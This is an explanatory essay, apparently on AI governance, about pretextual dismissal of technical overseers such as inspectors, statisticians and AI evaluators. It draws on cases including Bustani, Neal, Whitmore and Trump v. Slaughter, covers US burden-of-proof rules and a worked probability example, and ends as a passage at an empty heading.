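# Pretextual removal of technical overseers, and how AI oversight bodies can resist it

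## What is pretextual removal, and who are the technical overseers?

In April 2002, the member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) voted to dismiss its director-general, José Bustani. The OPCW inspects countries' compliance with the treaty banning chemical weapons. The United States had led the campaign against Bustani and said he managed the organisation badly. Bustani says Washington wanted him gone because inspections in Iraq would have undermined its case for invading.

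If Bustani is right, his dismissal was a pretextual removal, one in which the stated reason is not the decision-maker's real reason. Bustani was also a technical overseer, someone whose job is to test, inspect, audit or investigate a technology or an institution and report what they find. Other technical overseers include nuclear regulators, accident investigators, government statisticians and inspectors general, who are the internal watchdogs of US government departments. The term also covers the heads of AI evaluation institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and lab safety officers, who assess or limit the risks of an AI company's models from inside the company. These two jobs are only a few years old, so most of the evidence on what protects an overseer comes from older ones.

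How easily an overseer can lose the job depends first on the terms of appointment. Under removal at will, the employer or appointing authority needs no reason. For-cause protection allows dismissal only on certain grounds. In US statutes, these are usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A fixed term sets the period of office in advance, but it may come with or without for-cause protection.

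Bustani had a fixed term, due to end in May 2005, and the chemical weapons treaty contained no rule for removing him. He took his case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. In *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, the judges held that the fixed term itself protected him, because a head whom the member states could dismiss at their discretion would be open to pressure from them. They accepted that grave misconduct might exceptionally justify early dismissal, but only after a procedure in which the accused could answer the charges before an independent body. Bustani had no such procedure, and the judges called the reasons for his dismissal "extremely vague". They set the decision aside and awarded him his lost salary and 50,000 euros in moral damages. Because they had already found the dismissal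 unlawful on those grounds, they did not rule on his claim that the member states had misused their authority, and the judgment therefore leaves open whether his removal was pretextual.

### Disagreement, misconduct and pretext

Many dismissals that look bad are not pretexts, because the government gives its real reason. Donald Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, "without cause, citing purely policy differences", according to 6abc's *Supreme Court allows Trump firing of FTC commissioner*. Her lawsuit went to the Supreme Court, but the motive was clear. Canada's government was about as open in January 2008, when it fired Linda Keen, the head of the country's nuclear safety commission, after she refused to let a 50-year-old reactor restart following a maintenance shutdown. The reactor made medical isotopes,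 and the government said that her conduct could have cost lives, according to Ljunggren's *Canada sacks nuclear watchdog over reactor closure*. Dismissing a safety regulator over a safety decision may frighten her successors as much as an invented charge would, but it at least lets the public debate the actual reason.

Raising safety concerns also does not excuse an overseer from ordinary rules. The US Department of Labor's *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest* summarizes the case of Lockert, a quality control inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Lockert said his employer had fired him for reporting safety and quality problems. The employer said he had twice left his work area without permission. In 1989, a federal appeals court sided with the employer. It read the law as allowing a company to dismiss someone who has reported hazards if the company has reasonable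 grounds and is not retaliating.

The company's reason for dismissing Lockert would have been a pretext if its real motive was something else, even if he had left his post exactly as the company said. The US National Labor Relations Board, which polices the treatment of union members, calls a reason pretextual when it is "false or not in fact relied upon", in a 2019 ruling summarised by the Hawaii Employers Council (2019). The second half of that phrase matters more for overseers. In that case, the appliance maker Electrolux had dismissed an employee named Mason for insubordination. It had punished several other insubordinate workers more lightly, so the board concluded that insubordination was not the real reason. Mason's side still lost because nobody had proved that the real reason was her union activity, and an employer may hide a motive that is petty or embarrassing but lawful.

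A harsh, foolish or baseless reason is not a pretext if the employer sincerely holds it. According to one ruling in the Department of Labor digest, the dismissed person must show a "phony reason". In August 2025 Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after it published weak job figures. He called the figures "rigged" and gave no evidence (Camino Gonzalez, 2025, *Trump fires labor data chief over disappointing jobs report*). His reason was a pretext only if he did not believe it. A rule aimed only at insincere reasons would therefore not cover her dismissal if he sincerely held this groundless suspicion, even though the result for her was the same either way.

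The hardest cases are those in which the overseer admits the facts. David Neal was the UK's independent chief inspector of borders and immigration. The Home Office, the department he inspected, controlled the publication of his reports. In February 2024 he told the Daily Mail that hundreds of high-risk flights had landed without border security checking them. The Home Office accused him of publicising misleading data. The home secretary, James Cleverly, said in a statement to Parliament that he had ended the appointment because Neal "breached the terms of appointment and lost my confidence" (Home Office, *Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration*, 2024). Neal's term had a month left. He did not deny releasing the information; he told Civil Service World that there was a strong public interest in it and that the Home Office was not publishing his reports. A week later he told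 MPs that he had been "sacked for doing my job" and had fallen down over a clause in his contract (Home Affairs Committee, *One-off session with the former Inspector of Borders and Immigration*, 2024).

The breach was probably real, but it may not have been the reason for Neal's removal. His own evidence supports both readings. He described years of friction with the department, including over a report on small-boat arrivals that he said it had suppressed for about six months. But he also told the MPs that Home Office ministers had supported his reappointment, and that Cleverly had impressed him when they met. That does not sound like a department looking for an excuse to remove him, and a minister can honestly lose confidence in an inspector who takes unpublished findings to a newspaper. I would call the case undecided, since nobody has tested Cleverly's motive in court.

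Leaders use pretexts mainly when something forces them to give a reason for a removal. Trump needed none for Slaughter, because his lawyers argued that her statutory protection was unconstitutional, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed. They made no such argument about Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. In her case he cited allegations of mortgage fraud, which she calls "a manufactured pretext" in Semafor's *Supreme Court says Trump can’t fire Fed governor — for now*. Fear of publicity can also force a leader to give a reason, since dismissing a watchdog just after an unwelcome report will raise questions even if the law allows it. A law that requires reasons creates a temptation to invent them, but it also gives courts and journalists something to check.

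### The forms that stated grounds take

The same few grounds come up repeatedly. The examples here illustrate the form of the accusation. The Tennessee case is the only one in which a tribunal found that the employer's reasons were false.

- Personal misconduct: the mortgage-fraud allegation against Cook.
- Mishandled information: Neal's newspaper interview. OpenAI gave a ground of this kind in October 2026, the Associated Press reported, when it fired three safety researchers, who dispute its account.
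- Conflict of interest: in June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines, and cited conflicts of interest.
- Poor management: the US charges against Bustani, which included bad financial control and the destruction of staff morale.
- Reorganisation or abolition of the post: at the Tennessee Valley Authority's Watts Bar nuclear plant, a specialist named Overall raised concerns about faulty screws that could have delayed the plant's start-up. Within months managers made him choose between an insecure transfer and a move to an underfunded division, and they later laid him off.
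- Non-renewal: before the dispute over the interview, the prime minister's office had already refused Neal a second term. He told MPs that he did not know why.
- Pressure to resign: John Bolton, then a US under-secretary of state, gave Bustani 24 hours to go, by Bustani's account in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*. Bolton recalled offering him "a gracious and dignified exit".

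Non-renewal and resignation under pressure are the least visible of these forms of removal. Often nobody has to give a reason, so any count of formal dismissals will miss some overseers who lost their posts because of what they found.

### Why technical overseers are exposed

Technical overseers are easier to remove on a pretext than most employees, partly because so few outsiders can judge their work. In 2002 the US State Department said the OPCW was managing only 55 percent of its planned inspections, and Washington blamed Bustani's financial mismanagement. Brugger's *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (2002) reports that Bustani blamed "chronic underfunding" and a budget he said the United States had imposed. Either explanation could account for the shortfall, and to choose between them a diplomat would have had to know what an inspection programme ought to cost.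 The United States supplied 22 percent of the money and was behind on its payments. McEntarfer's work was just as hard for outsiders to assess. Axios' *Trump fires labor statistics chief after weak jobs report* (2025) described it as a "deeply technical" task. When Trump promised to replace her with someone more competent, few readers of the job figures could have judged whether she was incompetent.

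Overseers also handle secrets, so it is easy to accuse them of mishandling them, and risky for them to defend themselves in public because they may have to disclose more. Neal could not publish his own reports, and 15 were still unpublished when he lost his post. He could either wait for the department to publish them or break his terms by speaking out. An evaluator who has found a dangerous ability in an unreleased AI model may face a similar choice, since the finding that would justify speaking out may also be what they promised to keep confidential.

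British inspectors and commissioners are usually appointed by the ministers whose departments they oversee, and they depend on those departments for money and often for staff, as Rutter pointed out in *David Neal’s sacking shows why independent inspectors need more powers* (2024). Neal told MPs that his budget faced cuts of 5 percent a year, although the area he had to inspect had grown by 88 percent since the inspectorate began. The civil servant responsible for supporting his office dismissed him on a video call.

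The people being overseen can also leave the overseer in post but block access to information. In March 2026 Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security, told Congress that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office. He listed at least ten matters in which it had denied or delayed access to records, and said it had cut his staff off from important databases, according to The Standing's *DHS systematically obstructed its inspector general* (2026). The secretary, Kristi Noem, had also asked for a list of his pending investigations so that she could consider ending some.

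Removal can succeed even when the overseer later wins in court. Neal had no deputy, and he said nobody else could properly sign off his inspections, so they would stop until a successor arrived, which he expected to take six to nine months. Bustani won his case 15 months after the vote to remove him and a few months after the invasion of Iraq. The judgment awarded him money, but he had not asked for his job back, and by then the OPCW had another director-general.

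### Why someone must be able to dismiss them

Overseers should still be removable, because some will be incompetent, partisan or corrupt. The secrecy and difficulty of the work, which leave honest overseers vulnerable, can also protect bad ones. There is also a democratic objection to protecting overseers from removal, since voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. Caruso argued in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that for-cause protection had left officials making policy and bringing enforcement cases with "no meaningful check on their power". The argument is strongest for agencies such as the FTC, which issue binding rules and take companies to court. It seems weaker for a body that only tests and reports, although a slanted report can also do damage. Company boards have a similar worry, because they need to be able to trust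 a safety officer who has access to unreleased models.

Cuffari himself is the best evidence for this side. In 2024 a committee of his fellow watchdogs upheld allegations that he had abused his authority. *DHS Watchdog Repeatedly Misled Congress, Federal Probe Finds*, from the campaign group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), gives details, including a $1.4 million "retaliatory investigation" of whistleblowers. The committee recommended action "up to and including removal", but President Biden took no action. Cuffari was still in office in February 2026, according to Government Executive's *Democrats ask watchdog marked by past controversy to expedite reviews* (2026).

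The committee that investigates such complaints is slow. The US Government Accountability Office's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026) found that it received 16,245 complaints between October 2020 and March 2025, sent 460 forward for review and completed 15 investigations. Many of the rest may have been worthless, but nobody was making the second check that the committee's own policy required before it set a complaint aside as frivolous. The law allows 150 days for an investigation, but the quickest of the five completed investigations that the auditors examined closely took 427. A president who waited for that process before dismissing a corrupt inspector general could wait for most of a term.

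If Trump had dismissed Cuffari in March 2026, just after the letter about obstruction, he could have cited the 2024 findings. Those findings were serious and well documented, but they might still have been a pretext.

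## How can anyone tell whether the stated reason for a dismissal is the real one?

Officials rarely admit to a bad motive for a dismissal, and they usually hold the papers that might reveal one. US courts have worked on this problem for half a century, mostly in disputes about discrimination, free speech and whistleblowing. They break the question of motive into smaller questions and specify who must prove the answer to each, and to what standard. In most civil disputes, the side with the burden of proof must show that its version is more likely than not, a standard known as a preponderance of the evidence.

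### Who has to prove what

In 1965 the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas advertised for mechanics and turned down Green, a black civil rights activist it had laid off the year before. He had joined a protest against the company's hiring practices in which drivers stalled their cars to block the roads to its plant during the morning rush hour, and he had pleaded guilty to obstructing traffic. The company said it rejected him because he had taken part in such protests. Green said the real reasons were his race and his activism.

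In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), the Supreme Court set out what each side must show, and in what order. Green first had to show facts that would suggest discrimination if left unexplained: he belonged to a racial minority, he was qualified, the company rejected him, and it kept looking for people with his qualifications. The company then had to state a lawful reason, but it did not have to prove that this was its actual reason. The burden then returned to Green. As the Court restated the rule in 1981, the worker must prove that the stated reason was more likely than not a pretext for discrimination.

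The justices thought the company had a serious reason. Green had admitted his part in an illegal protest, and no law required the company to take him back. But they sent the case back to the trial court so that he could try to show that the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done something comparably serious.

An employer often has both a legitimate and an improper reason for a dismissal. Doyle, an untenured teacher in Ohio, had sworn at students, made an obscene gesture at two girls and argued with cafeteria staff. In February 1971 he told a radio station about a memo on teachers' dress. The school board declined to renew his contract, and the superintendent's letter cited both the gesture and the radio call. Lower courts held that the call was protected speech, which a public employer may not punish, and ordered the board to reinstate him because the call had played a "substantial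 part" in its decision.

In *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning. An employee must first show that protected conduct was a motivating factor in the decision. The employer can then defend itself by proving that it would more likely than not have made the same decision anyway. Without that defence, the Court said, Doyle could end up better off for having called the radio station than if he had done nothing. An incompetent inspector who expected to be dismissed could likewise protect his job by publishing a critical report. The ruling also helps overseers who have no job security, because Doyle could sue over a dismissal based on protected conduct even though the board could have dropped him for no reason at all.

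The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 made it easier for federal whistleblowers to win a challenge to their removal. The agency must first prove that its charges are more likely than not to be true. The employee then has to show only that a protected disclosure was a contributing factor, meaning that it played some part in the decision. The D.C. Circuit (2021) noted that circumstantial evidence is enough, such as an official acting shortly after learning of the disclosure. The agency must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. That standard is stricter than "more likely than not" because it requires a "firm belief", in the definition that the Federal Circuit quotes in *Bradberry v. Air Force* (2025).

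Congress set this high bar because the agency "controls most of the cards", according to an explanatory statement quoted in the Federal Circuit's *Whitmore v. Department of Labor* (2012). The agency drafts the documents, employs many of the witnesses and keeps the records of how it has treated other people. A worker who cannot get those records will probably lose under the McDonnell Douglas sequence, but under the 1989 law missing records can hurt the agency's case.

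### Must the boss bear a grudge?

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 extended the contributing-factor test to employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud or breaches of securities law. One of them was Trevor Murray, who wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS and had to certify that his reports were independent. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant the reports. UBS fired him about a month after his second complaint, although he had recently received a strong performance review. The bank said the dismissal was part of wider staff cuts after a rogue trader lost it $2 billion, according to National Mortgage News' *U.S. Supreme Court buttresses whistleblower law in defeat for UBS*.

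A jury sided with Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial court had not required him to prove "retaliatory intent". In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, according to Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024). The justices took retaliatory intent to mean something like animus, and held that a whistleblower need not prove it. An employer breaks the law if it treats someone worse because of a protected report, even without ill will. This matters for overseers inside companies because a manager may like and respect a safety officer and still remove them to placate an annoyed product team.

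In the Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), two of three appeals judges threw out Murray's verdict again because the trial judge had described a contributing factor as anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. They said that the report must have helped to cause the dismissal. They gave the example of a company that consults a lawyer before firing a whistleblower. The whistleblowing has affected how the company handles the firing, but it may have played no part in the decision to fire.

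Insurance Journal's *UBS Whistleblower Verdict Thrown Out Despite Supreme Court Win* (2025) reported that UBS no longer had to pay the $903,300 verdict or $1.77 million in legal bills. Murray appealed again, arguing in his *Murray v. UBS Securities Petition* (2025) that eight other appeals courts use the broader definition. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2025, leaving him without a final judgment in his favour almost 14 years after UBS fired him.

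About a dozen other federal whistleblower laws use the same standard, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Favor of Whistleblower Plaintiff* (2024). Sarbanes-Oxley itself would not obviously cover a lab safety officer who reported a dangerous model but no fraud or securities violation.

### Signs of a pretext

Judges usually weigh the three Carr factors, named after a 1999 case, when deciding whether a federal agency has met its clear-and-convincing burden: the strength of the agency's evidence, any motive to retaliate among the officials involved, and how the agency treats similar employees who are not whistleblowers. The case of Robert Whitmore shows how these factors apply to a technical overseer. He ran injury recordkeeping at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. From 2005 he told reporters,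 and later Congress, that OSHA was accepting impossibly low injury figures from employers.

In July 2007 Whitmore had a shouting match with his supervisor, Joe Dubois. Each man said the other had spat on him, and Whitmore threatened to "knock him into the basement". The Department of Labor, OSHA's parent department, put Whitmore on paid leave for two years and then removed him. He admitted most of the facts. An administrative judge found that the department would have dismissed him even if he had never spoken out. The Federal Circuit set that decision aside in 2012 because the judge had excluded or ignored much of the evidence in his favor.

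Some of that evidence was timing. Two days after Whitmore reported Dubois for running an illegal basketball betting pool, Dubois took away Whitmore's authority to appraise his own staff. The timing of the removal is harder to interpret. The department proposed it about six weeks after the Washington Post described Whitmore's disclosures and his long paid leave. Managers may have wanted revenge, or been embarrassed to be paying him to stay at home. Timing is also weak evidence when an overseer reports constantly, because any dismissal of a statistician who publishes monthly figures will come within weeks of a release. A break in a long pattern is stronger evidence. After his first critical press interview, Whitmore got his first middling appraisal in 35 years.

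Judges also look at whether the agency let others off for similar conduct. Dubois had yelled, spat and copied hostile emails to colleagues, and nobody disciplined him. The administrative judge refused to compare the two men because Whitmore had started the quarrel and threatened violence. The appeals judges thought this far too strict, since any two people differ in some way. They also wanted to hear from Adam Finkel, another whistleblower whom OSHA had removed. He was ready to testify that officials there had threatened to kill colleagues and faced no consequences. The judges called such comparisons "perhaps the most helpful inquiry" of the three. They are hardest to make for people at the top, because an agency has only one head and a court would have to look at predecessors or the heads of other bodies.

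Another sign is that investigators start with a person and look for an offence. The Whitmore investigation began with a real quarrel, but it soon focused on him instead of examining both men's conduct. The department hired David Morgan, a former OSHA employee, who chose witnesses from a list one of Whitmore's managers had made of people who could "attest to the bullying". Morgan called Whitmore a "lying dog" in an email. An OSHA official told Morgan that one witness statement was "not what we wanted".

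Skipped procedure can suggest that the decision came before the reasons, and it is stronger evidence of pretext than a complete procedure is of good faith. The same manager drafted a notice of Whitmore's removal two days before Morgan finished his report. OSHA shelved the draft, and in 2009 an official outside Whitmore's chain of command put forward a very similar one. A colleague wondered in an email whether that official had been "duped into signing what we had long ago decided". The procedure looked thorough on paper, since the investigator came from outside and neither the proposing nor the deciding official had managed Whitmore. But the judges warned that an agency can pick officials several steps removed from a whistleblower because they will look impartial.

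The judges also raised the possibility that the managers had provoked the offence. A colleague testified that Dubois had admitted altering Whitmore's timesheets to deprive him of leave, and an audit found 75 hours that had not been properly credited. The judges wrote that if courts ignored provocation, an agency could torment a whistleblower until he "acts out" and then lawfully remove him for it.

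No court decided whether the department had retaliated. The department settled for $820,000 in 2013, according to Government Executive's *Fired Whistleblower Receives $820K Settlement from Labor Department* (2013). The advocacy group PEER (2013) reported that Whitmore, then 66, agreed not to apply for another job at the department for 15 years.

### Changing stories and late discoveries

An employer's explanation may also conflict with its own records, or change once a lawsuit begins. The best-known ruling on such a conflict concerned a policy, not a dismissal. In 2018 the US commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department had asked for the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act. But documents indicated that his own department had gone to "great lengths to elicit the request", according to a passage quoted in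 Steptoe's *Supreme Court agrees with Judge Furman that census citizenship question was added*.

The Supreme Court voted five to four in June 2019 to send the decision back to the department. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of the enterprise," according to the Texas Tribune's *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold* (2019). The majority did not have to establish Ross's real reason or find it unlawful. SCOTUSblog's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) records that the justices found no breach of the Census Act or the Constitution's census clause. In the Electrolux case, by contrast, discrediting the stated reason was not enough.

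It is unclear how far the ruling would help a dismissed official. Ross had to justify his decision on a written record, but many dismissals leave little on paper. Some judges also think courts should stay out of such questions. According to WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that courts had "no authority to stick" their "nose into" whether Ross's stated reasons were his real ones.

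Employers sometimes find a better reason after the dismissal. Christine McKennon had worked at the Nashville Banner newspaper for about 30 years when it let her go at 62, telling her it was cutting staff. She sued for age discrimination. In pretrial questioning, she admitted that she had taken home copies of the company's confidential financial documents. The Banner then conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it had discriminated against her, but argued that taking the documents justified firing her anyway, according to Education Week (1995). Two lower courts agreed and threw out her claim.

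In 1995 the Supreme Court reversed the lower courts. The Banner could not have dismissed McKennon over documents that it did not yet know she had. But LexPlug's *McKennon v. Nashville Banner Publishing Co* explains that if an employer can show that the newly found misconduct would have led to dismissal on its own, the worker usually loses the right to reinstatement and gets back pay only up to the date of the discovery. This is a serious limit for overseers, because one who fears dismissal may well copy confidential material as proof. If the employer searches their files afterwards and finds the copies, the original reason is still a pretext, but the overseer may not get the job back.

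### How much does selective enforcement reveal?

A hypothetical calculation shows why judges care so much about who else broke the rule. Suppose there are 100,000 overseers, of whom 20 percent have a hostile boss, meaning one who wants them out because of what they have found, and 80 percent have an ordinary boss.

In case A, 30 percent of staff have broken a vague rule, perhaps by discussing work on a personal phone. An ordinary boss investigates 5 percent of staff and dismisses 2 percent of those caught breaking the rule. A hostile boss always investigates, and dismisses 90 percent of those caught. In case B, 1 percent of staff have committed a grave breach, such as selling test results to a company under inspection. An ordinary boss investigates 90 percent of these cases and a hostile boss investigates all of them, and both dismiss 95 percent of those they catch.

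| | Case A, hostile boss | Case A, ordinary boss | Case B, hostile boss | Case B, ordinary boss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers | 20,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Broke the rule | 6,000 | 24,000 | 200 | 800 |
| Broke it and faced investigation | 6,000 | 1,200 | 200 | 720 |
| Lost their jobs | 5,400 | 24 | 190 | 684 |

In case A, 5,424 people lose their jobs, and 5,400 of them had a hostile boss. So if all we know is that someone lost their job over the vague rule, the probability of an improper motive rises from 20 percent to about 99.6 percent. In case B, 190 of the 874 people who lose their jobs had a hostile boss, so the probability rises only to about 22 percent.

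The same result comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The starting odds of a hostile boss are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiply them by how much likelier the dismissal is under a hostile boss than under an ordinary one:

- Case A: (1 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.02) = 900. The odds become 0.25 × 900 = 225 to 1, which is a probability of 99.6 percent.
- Case B: (1 × 0.95) ÷ (0.90 × 0.95) = 1.11. The odds become 0.25 × 1.11 = 0.28 to 1, which is a probability of 22 percent.

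The factor of 900 in case A arises because a hostile boss is 20 times as likely to investigate and 45 times as likely to dismiss someone who has broken the rule. The share of staff who break the rule doesn't affect this factor, because it is the same under both kinds of boss. But a rule that more people break gives hostile bosses a pretext to remove more overseers. They can get rid of 27 percent of the overseers they want out with the vague rule, and less than 1 percent with the grave one.

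Everyone in the bottom row broke the rule, so the figures for motive do not show whether they deserved dismissal. In case B, ordinary bosses would have dismissed 171 of the 190 people whom hostile bosses dismissed, so an employer relying on the "same decision anyway" defence should usually win, even with an improper motive. In case A, ordinary bosses would have dismissed only six of the 5,400, so the defence should nearly always fail. Even then, ordinary bosses may have been too lax in enforcing the rule.

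The result for case A depends far more on how the organisation normally behaves than on the initial suspicion. If only 1 percent of bosses were hostile, the probability would fall from 99.6 percent to 90 percent. If instead ordinary bosses checked everyone and dismissed half of those who had broken the vague rule, it would fall to 31 percent. To apply the method to Neal, the British borders inspector, one would need to know how the Home Office treats other appointees who talk to newspapers without permission. Usually only the employer has that information, which is a strong argument for making the employer produce it.

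### Do high standards of proof protect wrongdoers?

Employers object that placing a heavy burden of proof on them lets bad staff use a complaint to avoid dismissal. UBS and its supporters told the Supreme Court that innocent companies would be held liable for legitimate dismissals. The justices answered that a company is not liable if it would have treated an otherwise identical employee the same way had that employee reported nothing. They accepted that the contributing-factor test protects employers less than the motivating-factor test does, but said that Congress had designed it that way.

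Agencies can meet the burden, sometimes with fairly soft evidence. Deborah Mouton-Miller was a supervisory auditor, still on probation, in the inspector general's office at the Department of Homeland Security. She told managers by email that the office's audit templates left out steps required by professional standards, and the office later moved her to a job without supervisory duties. In the Federal Circuit's *Mouton-Miller v. Department of Homeland Security* (2025), the government did not dispute that her emails had contributed to the move. It still won, although the office had not identified a comparable employee. Her supervisors testified that she micromanaged her staff and took criticism badly, and the judges saw little motive to retaliate because her complaints had not embarrassed anyone.

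Other whistleblowers have lost in the same way. The board that hears federal employees' appeals found that whistleblowing had contributed to the removal of Rickel, a Navy employee. But it also found clear and convincing evidence that the Navy would have removed Rickel anyway for failing to follow instructions, according to the 2022 ruling on FindLaw. An administrative judge reached a similar conclusion about a Department of Veterans Affairs doctor, according to the Federal Circuit's *McLean v. DVA* (2024). But in 2016 the appeals judges overturned a finding that an agency had met its burden of proof, as FEDmanager's *Appeals Court* reported. These few appeals cannot show how often wrongdoers keep their jobs or honest whistleblowers lose theirs, but they do show that making a complaint does not rule out dismissal.

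The objection is stronger on delay and cost. Whitmore had threatened his supervisor with violence. The department paid him for two years to stay at home, fought him in court for about three more, and then paid him $820,000. Some managers would rather keep a bad overseer than go through that. The Federal Circuit acknowledged the problem and said Congress had accepted it because the public was better off learning of official misconduct, even if an insubordinate employee became harder to dismiss.

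Under these rules, an employer that dismisses someone for a grave, well-documented breach should be able to meet even the higher standard. An employer that relies on a rule it normally ignores should expect to lose. Dismissals for incompetence are harder to judge because the evidence is mostly supervisors' opinions, and supervisors may have their own reasons for wanting the person gone.

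## Which overseers may US law still protect from dismissal at will?

Unless the law forbids some reasons for a dismissal, a court will not ask whether the stated reason is genuine. For more than a century, a US statute forbade most reasons for dismissing a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). On 29 June 2026, six of the nine US Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection was unconstitutional. Dozens of other agencies have similar protections, most of which are now in doubt.

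The ruling left Congress some room to protect other officials. Overseers who only investigate and report seem to have a better claim to protection than those who also enforce the law, but the Court did not say where the limit is.

### The rulings before 2026

The Constitution sets out how presidents appoint officials, but impeachment is the only method of removal it describes. The first major ruling on removal was *Myers v. United States* (1926), which arose after President Wilson fired Frank Myers, a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that an 1876 law required. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that because a president must see that the laws are carried out, he has to be able to remove subordinates he can no longer answer for.

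Nine years later the Court ruled the other way. Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner from the Hoover years who had called the agency "an instrument of oppression and disturbance and injury". Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for back pay. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the justices unanimously held that Congress could limit the grounds for removing a commissioner. They reasoned that commissioners exercised none of the president's own power. The FTC filled in the details of a general law, reported to Congress and heard cases, work the justices called "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial".

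In *Wiener v. United States* (1958), the Court applied the same reasoning to a commission that settled compensation claims from the Second World War. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), it allowed for-cause protection for an independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated senior officials. The counsel was an inferior officer, one who works under someone other than the president. The justices now asked whether the protection kept the president from doing his job, and decided seven to one that it did not.

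The Court then became more sceptical of such protections. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), it struck down for-cause protection for the bureau's sole director. It said presidents could generally remove executive officials at will, except members of some expert commissions and some inferior officers.

### The dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter

Trump had nominated Slaughter, a Democrat, in 2018, and the Senate had confirmed her unanimously. In March 2025 he fired her and Alvaro Bedoya, the only other Democrat, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. That left two Republicans on the five-seat commission. Slaughter and Bedoya were among dozens of commissioners and board members with for-cause protection whom Trump dismissed, according to the Congressional Research Service, and members of at least eight agencies sued.

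A district judge ordered Slaughter's reinstatement. The appeals court refused to suspend the order because the 1935 ruling had involved the same agency and the same clause. The Supreme Court suspended the order, and took the case before the appeals court had decided it.

Chief Justice John Roberts, who thought the case was not close, wrote the majority opinion. It overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor* and gave a broad test: "When an agency 'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties, it exercises executive power". The FTC does this when it issues binding rules, decides cases against companies in-house, or sues them. Anyone who exercises executive power in this way must be removable by the president at will.

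### The majority's argument and the dissent's replies

Roberts began with the opening words of Article II of the Constitution, which give "the executive Power" to one president. The framers had seen state governors who could act only with a council's consent, and they chose a single head instead. On this reading, everyone else who carries out the laws is the president's deputy.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, agreed that there is only one president but denied that this makes the president's power of dismissal unlimited. Parliament had often restricted the English Crown's power to dismiss its officers, and some early states did the same to their governors. Congress also creates the offices in the first place. She noted that Alexander Hamilton, a leading advocate of a single executive, had written that the Senate's consent would be needed "to displace as well as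 to appoint". Roberts replied that "displace" might have meant "replace", and that Hamilton later described removal as part of the executive power.

The majority then argued that a president cannot be responsible for people he cannot dismiss, and that voters need to know whom to blame. Sotomayor answered that the president already had considerable influence over the FTC. He could choose its chair, affect its budget and remove a commissioner who neglected the job, and the agency's priorities had visibly changed from one administration to the next. She also argued that the Constitution allows for other values, including continuity and impartial administration.

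This disagreement matters most for technical overseers, because their reports are useful only if readers believe that nobody pressured the overseers. But Roberts had a serious answer, writing that an agency outside the president's control is still subject to politics and often ends up deferring to Congress instead.

Both sides wrote at length about 1789, when the first Congress set up the first departments. James Madison argued that the power to remove officials belonged to the president and that the legislature could not reduce it. The House replaced a clause that seemed to grant the power with one that assumed the president already had it, and the majority treated this as settling the question.

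The dissenters said the House was deciding whether the Senate must consent to a removal, and had not considered whether Congress could limit the grounds for removal. They cited scholars who broadly support presidential power but agree with this reading. Roberts thought the two questions were the same, because Congress cannot limit a power that the Constitution gives the president.

The dissent seems right about what the House debated. Roberts's reply works only if the executive power includes an unlimited power to remove officials, which is what he was trying to prove. The events of 1789 therefore support his argument less than the space he gave them suggests.

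Roberts relied on the 1935 ruling's description of the FTC as exercising "no part of the executive power". Later rulings had treated rulemaking and enforcement as executive, so the FTC no longer met the test that had protected it. Sotomayor replied that the FTC could already investigate, make rules and bring enforcement actions in 1935. If Congress had since given it too much power, she argued, the Court could strike down the excess powers and keep the removal protection. She also said that *Myers* was about the Senate's role in removals, not limits on the grounds for them.

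The justices' last dispute was over how much weight to give reliance on the old rule. Congress had created dozens of agencies under it, with the agreement of more than a dozen presidents. Roberts said that long practice cannot make an unconstitutional arrangement valid. He cited the Court's 1983 decision to strike down legislative vetoes, which let Congress cancel executive decisions without passing a law. Congress had adopted nearly 300 of them over 50 years. Sotomayor answered that those vetoes had broken explicit constitutional rules for making law, whereas no clause mentions a presidential power of removal.

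Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about the result, which gives the president control over these agencies' powers to write rules and judge disputes as well as to enforce the law. Congress may have given the agencies all these powers because it thought their leaders would be independent.

### What the Court left open

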